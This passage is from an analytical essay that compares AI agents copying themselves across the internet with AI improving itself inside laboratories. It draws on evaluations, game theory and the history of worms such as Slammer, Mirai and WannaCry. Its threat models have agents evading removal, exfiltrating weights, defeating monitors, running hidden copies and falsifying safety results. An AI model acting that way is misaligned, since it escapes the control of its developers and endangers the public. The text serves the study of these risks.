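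But the original idea was less modest than the objection implies. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in their abstract that they expected systems capable of ARA to have wide-reaching consequences that would be hard to anticipate. Barnes took a middle position in the interview with Filan, saying that most of the risk is unlikely to come from ARA, but that ARA helps to answer the question "what is the first thing?" By this Barnes meant how AI could first become very destructive without depending on the resources of whoever started it.

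Other defenders of the concept argue that ruling out ARA rules out most of the direct danger from an agent acting alone, and that an agent with ARA would need only moderate skill at self-improvement to become alarming. Critics reply that the agent would need exceptional skill to keep up with laboratories that have far more computing power. The defenders are thinking partly of a future in which governments have slowed the laboratories down, because a rogue agent would not obey the slowdown. The critics answer that governments able to enforce a slowdown could also restrict rogue agents' access to computing power, though some defenders think this would be harder.

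The concept is most reliable as a source of reassurance. An agent that cannot do the easier parts of ARA, even with help and in favourable conditions, is unlikely to become a self-sustaining menace by its own efforts. Such a failure is little evidence against other dangers. In its March 2024 protocol for evaluating autonomous capabilities, METR lists several that its tests would miss, such as a model with superhuman skill in one scientific field, or one whose advice helps more people to start a pandemic. If an agent does reach the threshold, the amount of harm still depends on factors that the threshold does not measure, including how well people respond.

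In the same protocol, METR moved from a single threshold to a continuous measure, so that developers could see how quickly a model was approaching a dangerous level. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. The lowest level covers tasks of a few minutes, the highest covers tasks of 64 to 256 hours, and each level covers times four times as long as the one before. Evaluators average the agent's success rate within each level and add the averages to get a number L. The agent's score, or time horizon, is 4^L / 60 hours. METR described obtaining and maintaining computing resources as one component of some extreme risks, and thought that AI systems doing AI research by themselves might be an even greater concern.

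A single score can hide differences between capabilities, just as a single threshold can. In one of METR's worked examples, an imaginary agent does well on tasks of up to 16 hours, never succeeds at anything longer and scores 8.2 hours. Another scores only 2.8 hours because it is less reliable on short tasks, but it succeeds at a fifth of the longest ones, such as building a network of hijacked computers. METR hoped to develop separate scores for abilities such as social engineering and software development. In January 2026, it warned that doubling the time horizon in its later measurements does not double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures will probably be more complex and take people longer to fix (METR, 2026).

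Evaluators have since separated these capabilities in other ways. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) breaks autonomous replication into component capabilities and tests for those. When METR announced new funding in August 2026, it listed studying autonomous capabilities and tracking recursive self-improvement as separate projects.

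## The view that self-copying is dangerous even when the rest is weak

People who hold this view think it would be too late to act once an agent has the full set of capabilities. An agent that copies itself well and does everything else badly could still spread so widely that nobody ever finds all the copies. People or natural selection among its copies might later supply whatever it lacked at the start, whether money, skill or a reason to spread.

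### Why one surviving copy could be enough

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2024) gives the best-known version of the argument. It starts with a capable model that someone has published or leaked. People share the file on peer-to-peer networks, so no company or court can recall it, and anyone can build an agent on it. Suppose a chip costs $1 an hour to rent. If the agent can steadily earn more than that, it can pay for a second copy, and the two can pay for more. Segerie expects the number of copies to level off eventually, with the agents persisting somewhat like an endemic virus.

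Governments that then wanted to get rid of the agent could shut down the internet, but the world's logistics depend on it and cities would slowly starve. Restarting every machine at the big cloud providers would not be enough, because copies could lie dormant on private computers and people who still had the file could launch new ones. Segerie concludes that complete removal would cost far too much, while the agent "only needs to persist in one place to spread again".

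The first step is the strongest, and it holds whether or not the model can copy itself. In the last step, a surviving copy can start a new wave only if each copy still produces, on average, more than one other before someone removes it, a condition Segerie does not state. If companies have meanwhile closed the security holes it used, or it has lost its source of income, the survivor may remain a single copy. But removal does sometimes fail in the way Segerie fears. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions the malware Emotet, which was spreading again within a year of a police operation by eight countries.

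Segerie's "point of no return" also concerns a stronger agent than this view requires: one with full adaptation, which can hide successfully and resist shutdown. It might, for instance, retrain itself slightly so that its file no longer matches a known fingerprint. Segerie gives a 60% chance that such an agent would trigger an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control, but gives no estimate for early agents with incomplete adaptation. Segerie concedes that these early agents will probably be "very dumb" and that people could stop them if they caused too much disruption, but is unsure how firmly society would respond. They might even do more good than harm, which Segerie expects would encourage developers to keep racing ahead.

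So the difficulty of deleting a model does not by itself make a weak agent dangerous. Something has to supply the abilities it lacks.

### Release on purpose

A person could supply the capabilities an agent lacks. Segerie told a critic that the main reason for worry was an agent that someone launches with the sole goal of cloning itself as much as possible. In that case, no one needs to explain how an AI came to want to survive. The same person can rent the first server, provide the first money, remove the model's safety training and repair the scaffolding when it breaks.

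Air and colleagues point out that deliberate release faces fewer barriers than escape. A frontier model acting on its own would have to get its weights out of the developer's systems or recreate them, whereas someone releasing an open-weight model only has to download it. In the team's experiments, the two smaller models that copied themselves ran on a single chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Air and colleagues expect both criminals and groups linked to governments to be interested. Others may do it for fun. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes an entrepreneur who thinks it would be "really cool" to release self-replicating agents, and whom the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin tried and failed to dissuade.

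Repeated releases can also make up for poor copying. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves that unauthorised copies can keep growing in number even when each leaves fewer than one successor on average, if a growing source keeps adding new ones. The source in Cadotte's example is an expanding population of authorised agents, but people releasing agents would have the same effect. If each copy leaves 0.8 successors on average, a single release leads to about five installations in total before the copies die out. A hundred releases per generation would keep about 500 copies running.

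This argument is a good reply to anyone reassured that current models show little desire to spread. It is less convincing as an argument that self-copying is dangerous in itself. An agent that relies on a helper for constant repairs is vulnerable, because police can arrest the helper or the helper may lose interest. The more help the agent needs, the more the case resembles ordinary computer crime with a new tool.

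### Whether copying brings adaptation with it

Natural selection might replace the helper, making a population of clumsy agents skilful even if no individual agent learns anything. Segerie's argument about the longer term relies on this. Once people can no longer remove an agent, selection should favour behaviours that help it survive, such as playing dead to avoid elimination, and should eventually push it towards a full takeover.

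Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the conditions under which selection operates, taken from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention, or inheritance: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants propagate faster than others.

Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions for natural selection because they will differ in their goals and planning ability, developers will base new agents on old ones, and the more effective agents will spread further. Generations could be very short, since an AI might modify its code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Hendrycks expects selection to favor selfish agents, meaning those whose behavior helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it.

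Segerie repeats the title of Hendrycks's paper as a conclusion, but most of the paper is about how people select agents. In its main scenario, companies and armed forces choose which agents to use, and competition leads them to prefer agents with weaker constraints. Retention in this sense doesn't require an agent to copy itself, because a rival company can imitate the agent instead.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that AI systems are domesticated as long as people control which ones get built and released. Developers could select for docility, just as breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about "feral" AIs, which would copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money. But they add that such AIs would evolve only if they also had a source of variation, which most computer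 viruses lack.

Self-copying agents have the same problem. Each copy on a new machine inherits its weights unchanged, so selection has no differences to act on.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested what happens when copying does change the weights. The models were tiny, starting with 10,761 weights. Each produced a short program that copied the model's weights with small random changes. The program also contained a controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and models with better controllers left more offspring. Hintze ran populations of 100 at four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The first model handled half the trials correctly, and its working descendants improved only to an average of between 57% and 60% before progress stalled.

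At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as damage to the copying program built up. Twelve others stopped evolving because a mutation had disabled the line of the program that made the changes, so their copies were exact. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection can favor a model that copies itself exactly and loses no offspring to them. Such a model can take over the population and end the variation that selection needs.

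Another of Hintze's experiments gives the selection argument more support. Each model trained its successor from scratch on a text, and nearly all the variation fell on 64 letters that encoded the controller. From each set of 20 offspring, Hintze's program kept the best one that could itself reproduce. After 107 steps, or 75 minutes on one chip, the controller played perfectly. Selection worked quickly because the changes fell where they could help without breaking the copying. However, training every successor from scratch takes too much computation for large models. Hintze estimates that producing 100 reasonably good copies of a model with 0.6 billion parameters would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

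In a real agent, the nearest equivalent to those 64 letters is the text of its prompts and memory. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that a mutation can be as simple as the model adding something to its personality files or history, and that such agents can change a lot and still function. Scaffolding can vary too, but random changes to its code are likely to break it. A copy might also install a different model from its parent's. Selection among prompts, memories and scaffolding could produce agents that are more inclined to spread or better at it, but only within the limits of the model they run on.

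Raising those limits would require a better model or further training. A copy could take its parent's weights and fine-tune them (train them further) on text that it inherits and alters. Hintze considers this the main remaining route for large models but did not test it.

### What would make selection fast enough

Selection could turn a weak copier into a dangerous one within a few years only if several conditions held. Copies would have to differ in ways that their successors inherit and that do not break the copying. Those differences would have to matter more than luck, such as which copy happens to land near unprotected servers. The population would have to survive while it was still weak, and it could not be taken over by agents that copy themselves exactly.

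Enough generations would also have to pass. Air and colleagues' agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, but a population that doubled every hour would pass a million in 20 hours and soon run out of suitable machines. After that, a new copy could start only where an old one had been removed, so generations would pass only as fast as copies were removed. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If defenders removed each copy on the day they found it, there would be about 36 generations a year, and even the 107 steps of Hintze's block-catching experiment would take about three years. Turnover would be faster if copies took machines from one another.

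Adaptation would be quicker if the changes were not random. In their 2026 work on "evolvable AI", Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, explains in its summary of their work that such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. But an agent that can redesign itself well is already good at adapting, so its adaptation no longer comes from copying alone. Some defenders of the selection argument accept that evolution is slower than deliberate design and expect people who work on open models to make most of the improvements, but then the argument depends on human help again.

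### An unchanging copy as a known target

Another difficulty for this view is that if all copies are the same, defenders need to study only one. They can fingerprint its weights, search for matching files elsewhere and close the security holes the agent uses. Each month they learn more about an agent that passes nothing it learns on to its successors.

One reply is that the fingerprint identifies a public model, which many people run lawfully. Air and colleagues point out that large model transfers and servers running models are routine. Their agents also moved the weights by several methods and configured each installation differently, so defenders could not rely on one pattern. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so new installations could appear faster than people could investigate the old ones.

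Copies with identical weights can also behave differently. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that works out an attack for each machine. When a machine resists, they write, other replicas try again, "each sampling a fresh reasoning trajectory", until one succeeds (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 467*). They add on their research site, CleverHans, that patching a single vulnerability can stop a traditional worm but not this one.

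These replies show that finding and removing identical copies could be hard. But the last one is inconsistent with part of the original claim, because an agent that devises a new attack for each machine is good at tactical adaptation, even if its weights never change. An agent that is weak at adapting has a narrower range of methods, which defenders can explore in advance by running the same public model against their own systems. They would still have to fix the weaknesses they found, including those on old machines that nobody maintains.

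## The view that rising capability is the graver danger and needs no spread

Leading laboratories keep building better models while defenders study an agent that never changes. People who think rising capability is the graver danger care more about this progress than about whether anyone can find every copy of that agent. They think the danger depends on how capable the strongest systems become, and developers deliberately run those systems in their own data centres.

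### Why an agent on the run would fall behind

The critics who saw ARA as a benchmark rather than a threat made this case in reply to Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. They mainly argued that an escaped agent would struggle to keep up with the leading laboratories. With a thousandth of one laboratory's computing power, the agent would need almost three years to run experiments that take the laboratory a day, and by then defenders would have much newer models.

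It could not easily solve this by growing. A few copies on neglected machines attract little attention, but an agent that spends millions of dollars on computing is in effect a large criminal organisation, with many more ways to get caught. The critics compared the fear of such agents to worrying about North Korea's nuclear weapons programme while the United States and China race to invent far more destructive weapons. North Korea could do some harm, but it would fall further behind as the race continued, and if the two powers decided to stop racing, they could make North Korea stop too.

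The critics made an exception for superintelligent systems, which could hide, earn money and improve themselves at the same time. But such a system would most likely come from a laboratory.

This argument assumes that the agent has to make its own progress. It might instead steal a laboratory's latest model or replace its own with a newer open-weight model. It would then still trail the laboratories, but the gap would not keep growing. It could also do damage without matching them, because it only has to beat the defences of the machines it attacks, and many hospitals and factories run old, poorly secured systems. The comparison with laboratories is a good reason to doubt that a fugitive agent would take over the world, but it does little to show that the agent would be harmless. The critics replied to Segerie that even an agent that killed some people and that nobody could remove would do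 very little harm compared with the benefits of AI.

### What a system inside a company does not need

The agent in Wijk's 2023 definition of autonomous replication and adaptation needs an income, spare machines and some way of surviving opposition. A system that improves inside its developer's data centre needs none of these, because the developer pays for the electricity, replaces broken chips and keeps intruders out. The system also has some of the best hardware in the world, and it doesn't have to hide its progress because the developer wants it to improve.

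In the most extreme of the three scenarios in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems design and build their own successors while people mostly check the work, and progress is as fast as the supply of computing and gains in efficiency allow. The rare misbehaviour seen in today's models could then compound from one generation to the next, growing more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. None of this requires a stolen file or a hijacked server. Anthropic also considers a better outcome, in which the models are well enough aligned to find safety solutions that people have missed, or to halt development if they can't. It says it is least certain about this part of the scenario.

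For misbehaviour to compound, a flaw in one model has to affect the next. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a workshop of 20 experts, describes several ways this could happen. An agent might plant dangerous knowledge or goals in the training data it writes for other models, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report harmful behaviour when grading another model. These are all deliberate acts by an agent with bad goals, but a grader could also miss a flaw unintentionally if it has the same blind spot as the model it grades.

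The harm still has to reach people outside the company, and it will when the company sells the product. Hospitals, banks and ministries would install a flawed system under ordinary contracts. On this view, a dangerous system could therefore end up almost everywhere without having to copy itself.

How fast all this could happen is uncertain. When one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit the overall pace, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The limit offers only limited reassurance, since the slow part is human oversight and a company in a hurry can remove the delay by leaving more of the checking to AI. Anthropic already has Claude look for bugs and security flaws in proposed changes.

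### Two thresholds for automated AI research

Clymer and colleagues separate the dangers of handing research over to AI agents from the dangers of very fast improvement. They set a threshold for each and recommend safeguards for developers to have in place before reaching it. They offer these non-binding thresholds as aids to discussion.

A developer reaches the automation threshold when giving up its AI agents would cost it more productivity in software research than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By its own staff's estimates, Anthropic has probably passed this point: in a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and a little more than double would be enough. (The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower than four.)

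Besides the sabotage described above, agents at this stage might use the company's computing for their own purposes, which Clymer and colleagues call unauthorised internal deployment. They might research ways to defeat their monitors, or tamper with the development servers so that staff no longer know what is running on them. Clymer and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that concealed its code from Iranian scientists. An agent could even run hidden copies of itself this way without leaving the company's servers. By the time agents reach this threshold, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and judged to be safe, and should have tools that detect serious misuse of computing.

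The threshold for fast improvement is potentially higher, and AI may never reach it. It requires that AI agents be able to bring themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities:

- quickly, for example within a year;
- with little human help, meaning no more than a handful of people with general technical skills;
- with little computing, meaning less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training at the time.

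Catastrophic capabilities are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

The limit on computing is generous enough that a system needing 50 times a frontier developer's training computation would still qualify, but no escaped agent could gather that much unnoticed. Agents could therefore cross this threshold inside a large company long before they could outside one.

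Clymer and colleagues suggest two routes to such fast improvement. Agents might improve the algorithms they are built on, which would make them better at improving algorithms. Or the learning method might stay fixed while a model writes training data, learns from it and then writes better data. The researchers are highly uncertain whether either route would lead to rapid gains. If one did, it would be hard for safety measures and governments to keep up. In April 2025 the American and British AI institutes tested models only before public release, and could not track what companies were using internally. Developers should therefore tell their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, even if the system has never left the company.

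### The off switch and the people who hold it

People who worry more about spread have a strong objection. While a system stays inside one company, people can switch it off, courts can hold its owner responsible and inspectors can visit the premises. They can do none of this once it has spread. The safeguards that Clymer and colleagues recommend depend on these controls too, because a government can order a developer to understand its training process or report a risk, but cannot give such orders to an agent running on thousands of strangers' computers. On this argument, spread could make permanent even a modest mistake that people could have corrected while the system was in one place.

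One reply is that an off switch is useful only if its owner wants to use it, and competition may give the owner reasons not to. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, examines this with game theory. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to start a process of recursive self-improvement. Starting one brings a benefit of 1 to the developer who does so and nothing to the other. Each process also does expected damage *r* to both of them, so if both start, each suffers 2*r*. When *r* is 3/4, the outcomes are as follows, with A's result given before B's:

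| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| A holds back | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gains 1/4 by starting and nothing by holding back. If B starts, A loses 1/2 by starting too, but 3/4 by holding back. So A does better by starting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both start and both lose 1/2, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each developer accepts damage of 3/4 to itself for a benefit of 1 and ignores the equal damage it does to the other.

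The result depends on *r*. If *r* is below 1/2, both developers gain when both start. If it is above 1, starting harms even the developer that starts, so neither has a reason to. Most participants at an AI safety event that Conitzer attended in October 2026 would have put *r* well above 1. If they are right and developers agree with them, the race should stop by itself.

That conclusion changes if a second process adds no risk. This could happen if such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but if one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well too, since that won't change whether the house burns. With *r* at 3/2, each developer loses 1/2 when both start, while one that holds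 back alone loses 3/2. Neither wants to be the only one to hold back, even though both would be better off if both did. Conitzer suspects that people could drift into this position by habit, having always lit smaller candles without an accident.

The two games require different agreements. In the flammable house game, a developer that is confident its rival will hold back has no reason to start, so credible assurance is enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each can gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so there must also be penalties. In both games, the developers need to be able to check on each other, and Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

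Conitzer's deliberately simple model treats the developers as identical and reduces a gradual process to a single button press. The same payoffs could describe two groups deciding whether to release self-copying agents for profit. So the model explains how well-informed owners might not use the off switch, but it gives no reason to think self-improvement is worse than spread.

Inspection also has weaknesses, because inspectors can visit a data centre without understanding what happens there. Conitzer doubts that a judge deciding on bail would often overrule an opaque program that labels the defendant high-risk. It would be much harder to overrule a superhuman system's assessment that its even more capable successor can be trusted. Some researchers hope to hand AI safety work to AI. If they hand over all of it, the last safety work people do will be building the system that takes over this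 work, and they will have to get it right without fully understanding what will follow.

These are good reasons not to rely too much on the off switch. Still, an inspector who does not understand a system can recommend shutting it down for that reason, and a company can do so, but nobody can shut down copies spread across machines they cannot find.

### When an improved system leaves

Improvement and spread can also happen one after the other. Clymer and colleagues describe agents that send their own software onto the internet, acquire resources and keep improving, becoming extremely dangerous only months or years later. Thieves could also steal the software and use it to build stronger systems without hiring a large research staff. Developers therefore need security that stops both their own AI systems and well-resourced attackers from taking critical software. Clymer and colleagues expect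 this to require years of work.

An agent that escapes early has to improve on poor hardware while hiding, whereas one that first improves in a laboratory already has abilities that would make hiding and earning money much easier. Supporters of this view can fairly say that the growth in capability made the later escape so dangerous. But a laboratory that prevents the escape keeps the chance to switch the system off, even if it still has a dangerous system on its premises.

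The policy proposals of autumn 2026 partly follow this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second, closer to the fear of spread, was that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but not a pause.

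## What computer malware shows about spreading, staying and doing damage

For more than twenty years, people have built networks of hijacked computers like the one Amodei fears. They do this with malware, which is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. Malware research has more evidence than any other field about programs that copy themselves outside a laboratory. Many of these programs do one thing very well and the rest badly or not at all, so their histories give some idea of what each ability achieves without the others.

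### The parts of a worm

A worm is a program that copies itself across a network by exploiting security flaws. The first to become widely known was the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that escaped. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, classify worms by five factors:

- Target discovery is how the worm finds other machines. Many worms try addresses at random. Others look for addresses stored on the infected machine, or wait until another machine makes contact.
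- The carrier is how the code reaches the target. A worm may send itself as part of the attack, have the victim's machine fetch the rest over a second connection, or hide in ordinary traffic.
- Activation is how the code starts running. The ILoveYou worm needed someone to open it, while Code Red started itself by exploiting web servers that were always on.
- The payload is whatever the code does apart from spreading, such as relaying spam or erasing files.
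- The attacker is whoever releases the worm, for reasons that range from curiosity and pride to profit, protest and war.

Weaver and colleagues say that a worm's carrier, activation and payload are independent of one another, so a worm writer can change one and keep the rest. They do not include target discovery, which affects the choice of carrier. A worm gains little from hiding in ordinary messages if it also probes thousands of random addresses, because the probing exposes it.

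Worms with no payload, or one that did not work, were by far the most common. A worm with a broken payload spreads just as well, but a bug in the spreading code usually stops it from spreading. The famous cases are therefore a biased sample. Worms that failed to copy themselves got little attention, so the record shows what successful copiers can do and very little about how often copying fails.

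### An intruder's separate aims

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' techniques grouped under 15 tactics, which are the intruders' reasons for using them. Three of the tactics correspond to staying, spreading and doing damage. Persistence covers ways of keeping access across restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. Lateral Movement covers entering and controlling other systems on a network. Impact covers disrupting systems or tampering with data and business processes.

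An intruder can achieve lateral movement, persistence or impact without the other two. Someone who wipes a company's disks on the first day has impact without persistence, and a spy may keep access for years without disrupting anything. Lateral movement doesn't require copying malware, since an intruder with a stolen password can log in to the next machine.

ATT&CK has no tactic for adapting. The closest are stealth and defence impairment, which MITRE created in April 2026 by splitting its old category of defence evasion (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Neither requires adaptation, since a program can hide or switch off a virus scanner with one fixed trick. ATT&CK describes human adversaries, who can choose another technique when the first one fails, so it has little need for a separate adaptation tactic. A 2026 threat matrix applies the ATT&CK scheme to AI agents.

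### Two worms that a restart removes

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that pace, one infection becomes 65,000 in little more than two minutes. Growth soon slowed because the copies were competing for the same network capacity, but the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The same team's *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) estimates that it infected at least 75,000 machines.

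The program was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. It had no payload and ran only in memory, so restarting a server removed it, though a server without Microsoft's patch could be infected again. Its author had made two mistakes in the code for choosing random addresses, so a single copy could never reach large parts of the internet. The mistakes hardly mattered, because thousands of copies started from different random numbers and so could reach different addresses.

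Slammer had no payload, but infected machines sent out so much traffic that airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed and an emergency call centre near Seattle lost its data-entry terminals. Copying alone can therefore do harm, provided it uses up something other people need. Slammer did so because it spread extremely fast, and a slower worm with no payload might have gone almost unnoticed.

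Slammer stopped spreading mainly because it ran out of vulnerable machines to infect. The spread of a worm that tries random addresses follows a logistic curve. The share of vulnerable machines infected grows at the rate *Ka*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share already infected and *K* is the initial rate at which each copy infects other machines. Growth slows as *a* approaches 1 because nearly every vulnerable machine a copy finds already has the worm. Many networks began filtering out Slammer's traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but, as *Inside the Slammer Worm* points out, did nothing to limit the spread. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier that would have prevented the infections.

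Mirai, which appeared on 1 August 2016, spread more slowly and lasted much longer. It infected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying common factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports that the number of infected devices doubled about every 75 minutes at first and reached nearly 65,000 in 20 hours. It then settled at between 200,000 and 300,000. Mirai's operators used these devices in more than 15,000 attacks that flooded websites and other services with traffic.

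Mirai also disappeared when a device restarted, because it deleted its own file once it was running to conceal itself. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that restarting gave little protection to a device with an unchanged password, since Mirai could quickly infect it again. This suggests that Mirai did not need to persist on any one device, because reinfection had much the same effect.

The evidence for that account is mixed. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) followed 220 infected customers of a European internet provider. When the researchers connected vulnerable devices in a laboratory, Mirai reinfected them within minutes. But only 5% of the customers who removed Mirai had another infection in the next five months. Even when nobody told customers about the problem, between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared, probably because restarting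 the device removed the malware. The researchers considered several explanations for the difference between homes and the laboratory but found none satisfactory. If their customers were typical, the number of devices Mirai controlled depended more on infecting new devices than on reinfecting old ones.

Cutting off customers with infected devices from most of the internet until they dealt with the problem cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, while emailing customers made no measurable difference. Many customers ran antivirus software on their PCs, which could not have removed malware from a camera.

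Mirai's original author published its source code at the end of September 2016, and rival botnet operators turned it into dozens of variants. In late November one variant gained a new way to infect home routers, which pushed total infections to a brief peak of 600,000. Deutsche Telekom soon patched its customers' routers, and the total fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Infections at one Colombian network operator had fallen by 98.5%, which Antonakakis and colleagues take as a sign that some network operators had intervened.

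People wrote the new variants of Mirai, which then removed one another from the devices they infected. This looks rather like the natural selection that Hendrycks and Segerie expect among AI agents, but nothing in the record suggests that Mirai would have found the routers' weakness by itself.

### Conficker and WannaCry

Unlike Slammer and Mirai, Conficker could stay on a computer after a restart. It appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it used, and infected millions of computers. It set itself to run whenever Windows started and blocked access to security companies' websites. Every day, each copy calculated a list of web addresses where its operators might have left instructions.

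Security companies and researchers responded by registering or blocking those addresses before Conficker's operators could use them. Early in 2009 the operators raised the number of addresses from 250 to 50,000 a day, so the defenders had to enlist organisations around the world that manage national web addresses. That April a new version installed spam software and a fake antivirus program on some machines, but the operators did little with Conficker afterwards. About a million computers were still infected six years after it first appeared.

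Like the endemic virus that Segerie imagines, these survivors could not all be removed. Yet they did little harm apart from the cost of cleaning up. The patch limited new infections, the loss of contact with the operators limited what anyone could do with existing ones, and the numbers fell as people replaced their computers. An AI agent might remain more dangerous after losing contact with its operators, because it can decide what to do without instructions.

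WannaCry, by contrast, did most of its damage within days. It appeared on 12 May 2017, encrypted the files on each computer it infected and demanded a ransom. Guan and colleagues note that it hit hundreds of thousands of systems and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, although a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for months.

WannaCry contained a check that became its kill switch. Before encrypting anything, it tried to contact a certain web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the unregistered address in the code and registered it on the first day. After that, most new copies that could reach the address did nothing, but computers that WannaCry had already encrypted stayed encrypted.

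WannaCry supports the claim that an attacker lacking a capability has a weak point. Registering a cheap domain name stopped copies all over the world, and none of them could remove their check for it. But such a weak point may give defenders little protection. WannaCry had already closed parts of hospitals after spreading for less than a day, and the kill switch worked only on WannaCry. NotPetya, which exploited the same flaw later that year, caused more than $10 billion of damage.

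Judging by these cases, the number of copies also seems to be a poor measure of danger. Conficker infected far more machines than WannaCry but did far less harm. The harm depended more on the payload and on whether victims could carry on without their computers.

### How Emotet came back

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank logins. Its operators later used it to install other criminals' software, including ransomware, on victims' computers. Weaver and colleagues' 2003 taxonomy had already listed "access for sale" as a type of payload. Emotet spread mainly through email attachments that people had to open, which the taxonomy classes as human activation.

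In January 2021 police took over the servers of the Emotet malware, and that April they used them to remove it from infected computers. Emotet returned in November, when another criminal operation, TrickBot, installed a new version on machines it already controlled. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros, small programs inside Office documents, in files from the internet. Emotet had relied on macros, and its operators switched to other types of file.

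This makes Emotet weaker support than it first seems for Segerie's fear that one surviving copy could start everything again. The police had removed the copies quite successfully, but they had not caught everyone behind Emotet. The remaining operators had the source code and useful contacts. They adapted the malware themselves, and they could rebuild the network because their knowledge was not stored on the machines the police had cleaned. For an AI agent, the equivalent of these operators might be a human sponsor, or a copy that had kept the agent's memory as well as its weights.

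### Matching malware to the five capabilities

Several malware functions resemble the five capabilities of an AI agent, though none of the matches is exact.

| Capability of an agent | Nearest function in malware | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying | Target discovery, carrier and activation together; some lateral movement | A worm needs only a small file and an ordinary machine |
| Upkeep | Persistence; updates that fix bugs | The victim pays for power and repairs |
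| Resource acquisition by theft | Infection itself; extortion, spam and the sale of access | The money goes to the operators |
| Resource acquisition by honest work | No counterpart | Malware has nothing lawful to sell |
| Tactical adaptation | Updates and new variants | People devise the changes |
| Capability growth | No counterpart | An update adds a function, not general ability |

The table leaves out payload and impact because doing damage is not one of the five capabilities. Payload and impact correspond more closely to an agent's purpose. An agent could be excellent at all five capabilities and do little harm. It could also do serious harm with hardly any of them, as WannaCry did when it closed hospital departments.

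Updates come closest to making a fixed program adaptive. Weaver and colleagues describe a worm called Hybris that looked for new modules on internet discussion groups and checked their digital signatures before running them. Such updates could add exploits to a worm and fix its bugs after release. But someone had to write and sign every module, and the worm did not get better at anything its author had not thought of.

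Almost every way of making money with malware harms someone, who may complain or call the police, and these reports help defenders find it. An agent that earned money by writing software for satisfied customers would prompt no such reports. Investigators would have to look for it in other ways, and some of its customers might not want it found.

### How far the comparison holds

Malware mostly uses separate pieces of code to spread, persist and do damage, so a program can easily lack one of these functions. Slammer had no payload because nobody wrote one. A language model has no separate modules for repairing servers and finding customers. The same weights may supply both skills, so an agent's capabilities could emerge closer together in time than a worm's. It is also harder to confirm that an agent lacks a capability. An analyst can read Slammer's 376 bytes and establish that it will never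 try to survive a restart. Nobody can do this with a model's weights, and an agent that has never repaired a server may be able to but have had no reason to.

Relying on one model for everything also gives an agent a weakness that worms don't have. The model can refuse to take part, as Qwen did in most of Air and colleagues' runs, and the agent has no separate copying routine to carry on without it.

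The second difficulty is that malware looks much more adaptable than it is when people count its authors as part of it. The examples that spread or survived without their authors' help are Slammer, which never changed, and Conficker after 2009, which achieved little. They are the best historical evidence about copying without adaptation, and they are fairly reassuring about what happens after the first wave. They are less useful as a guide to programs like the AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues built, which works out its own attacks.

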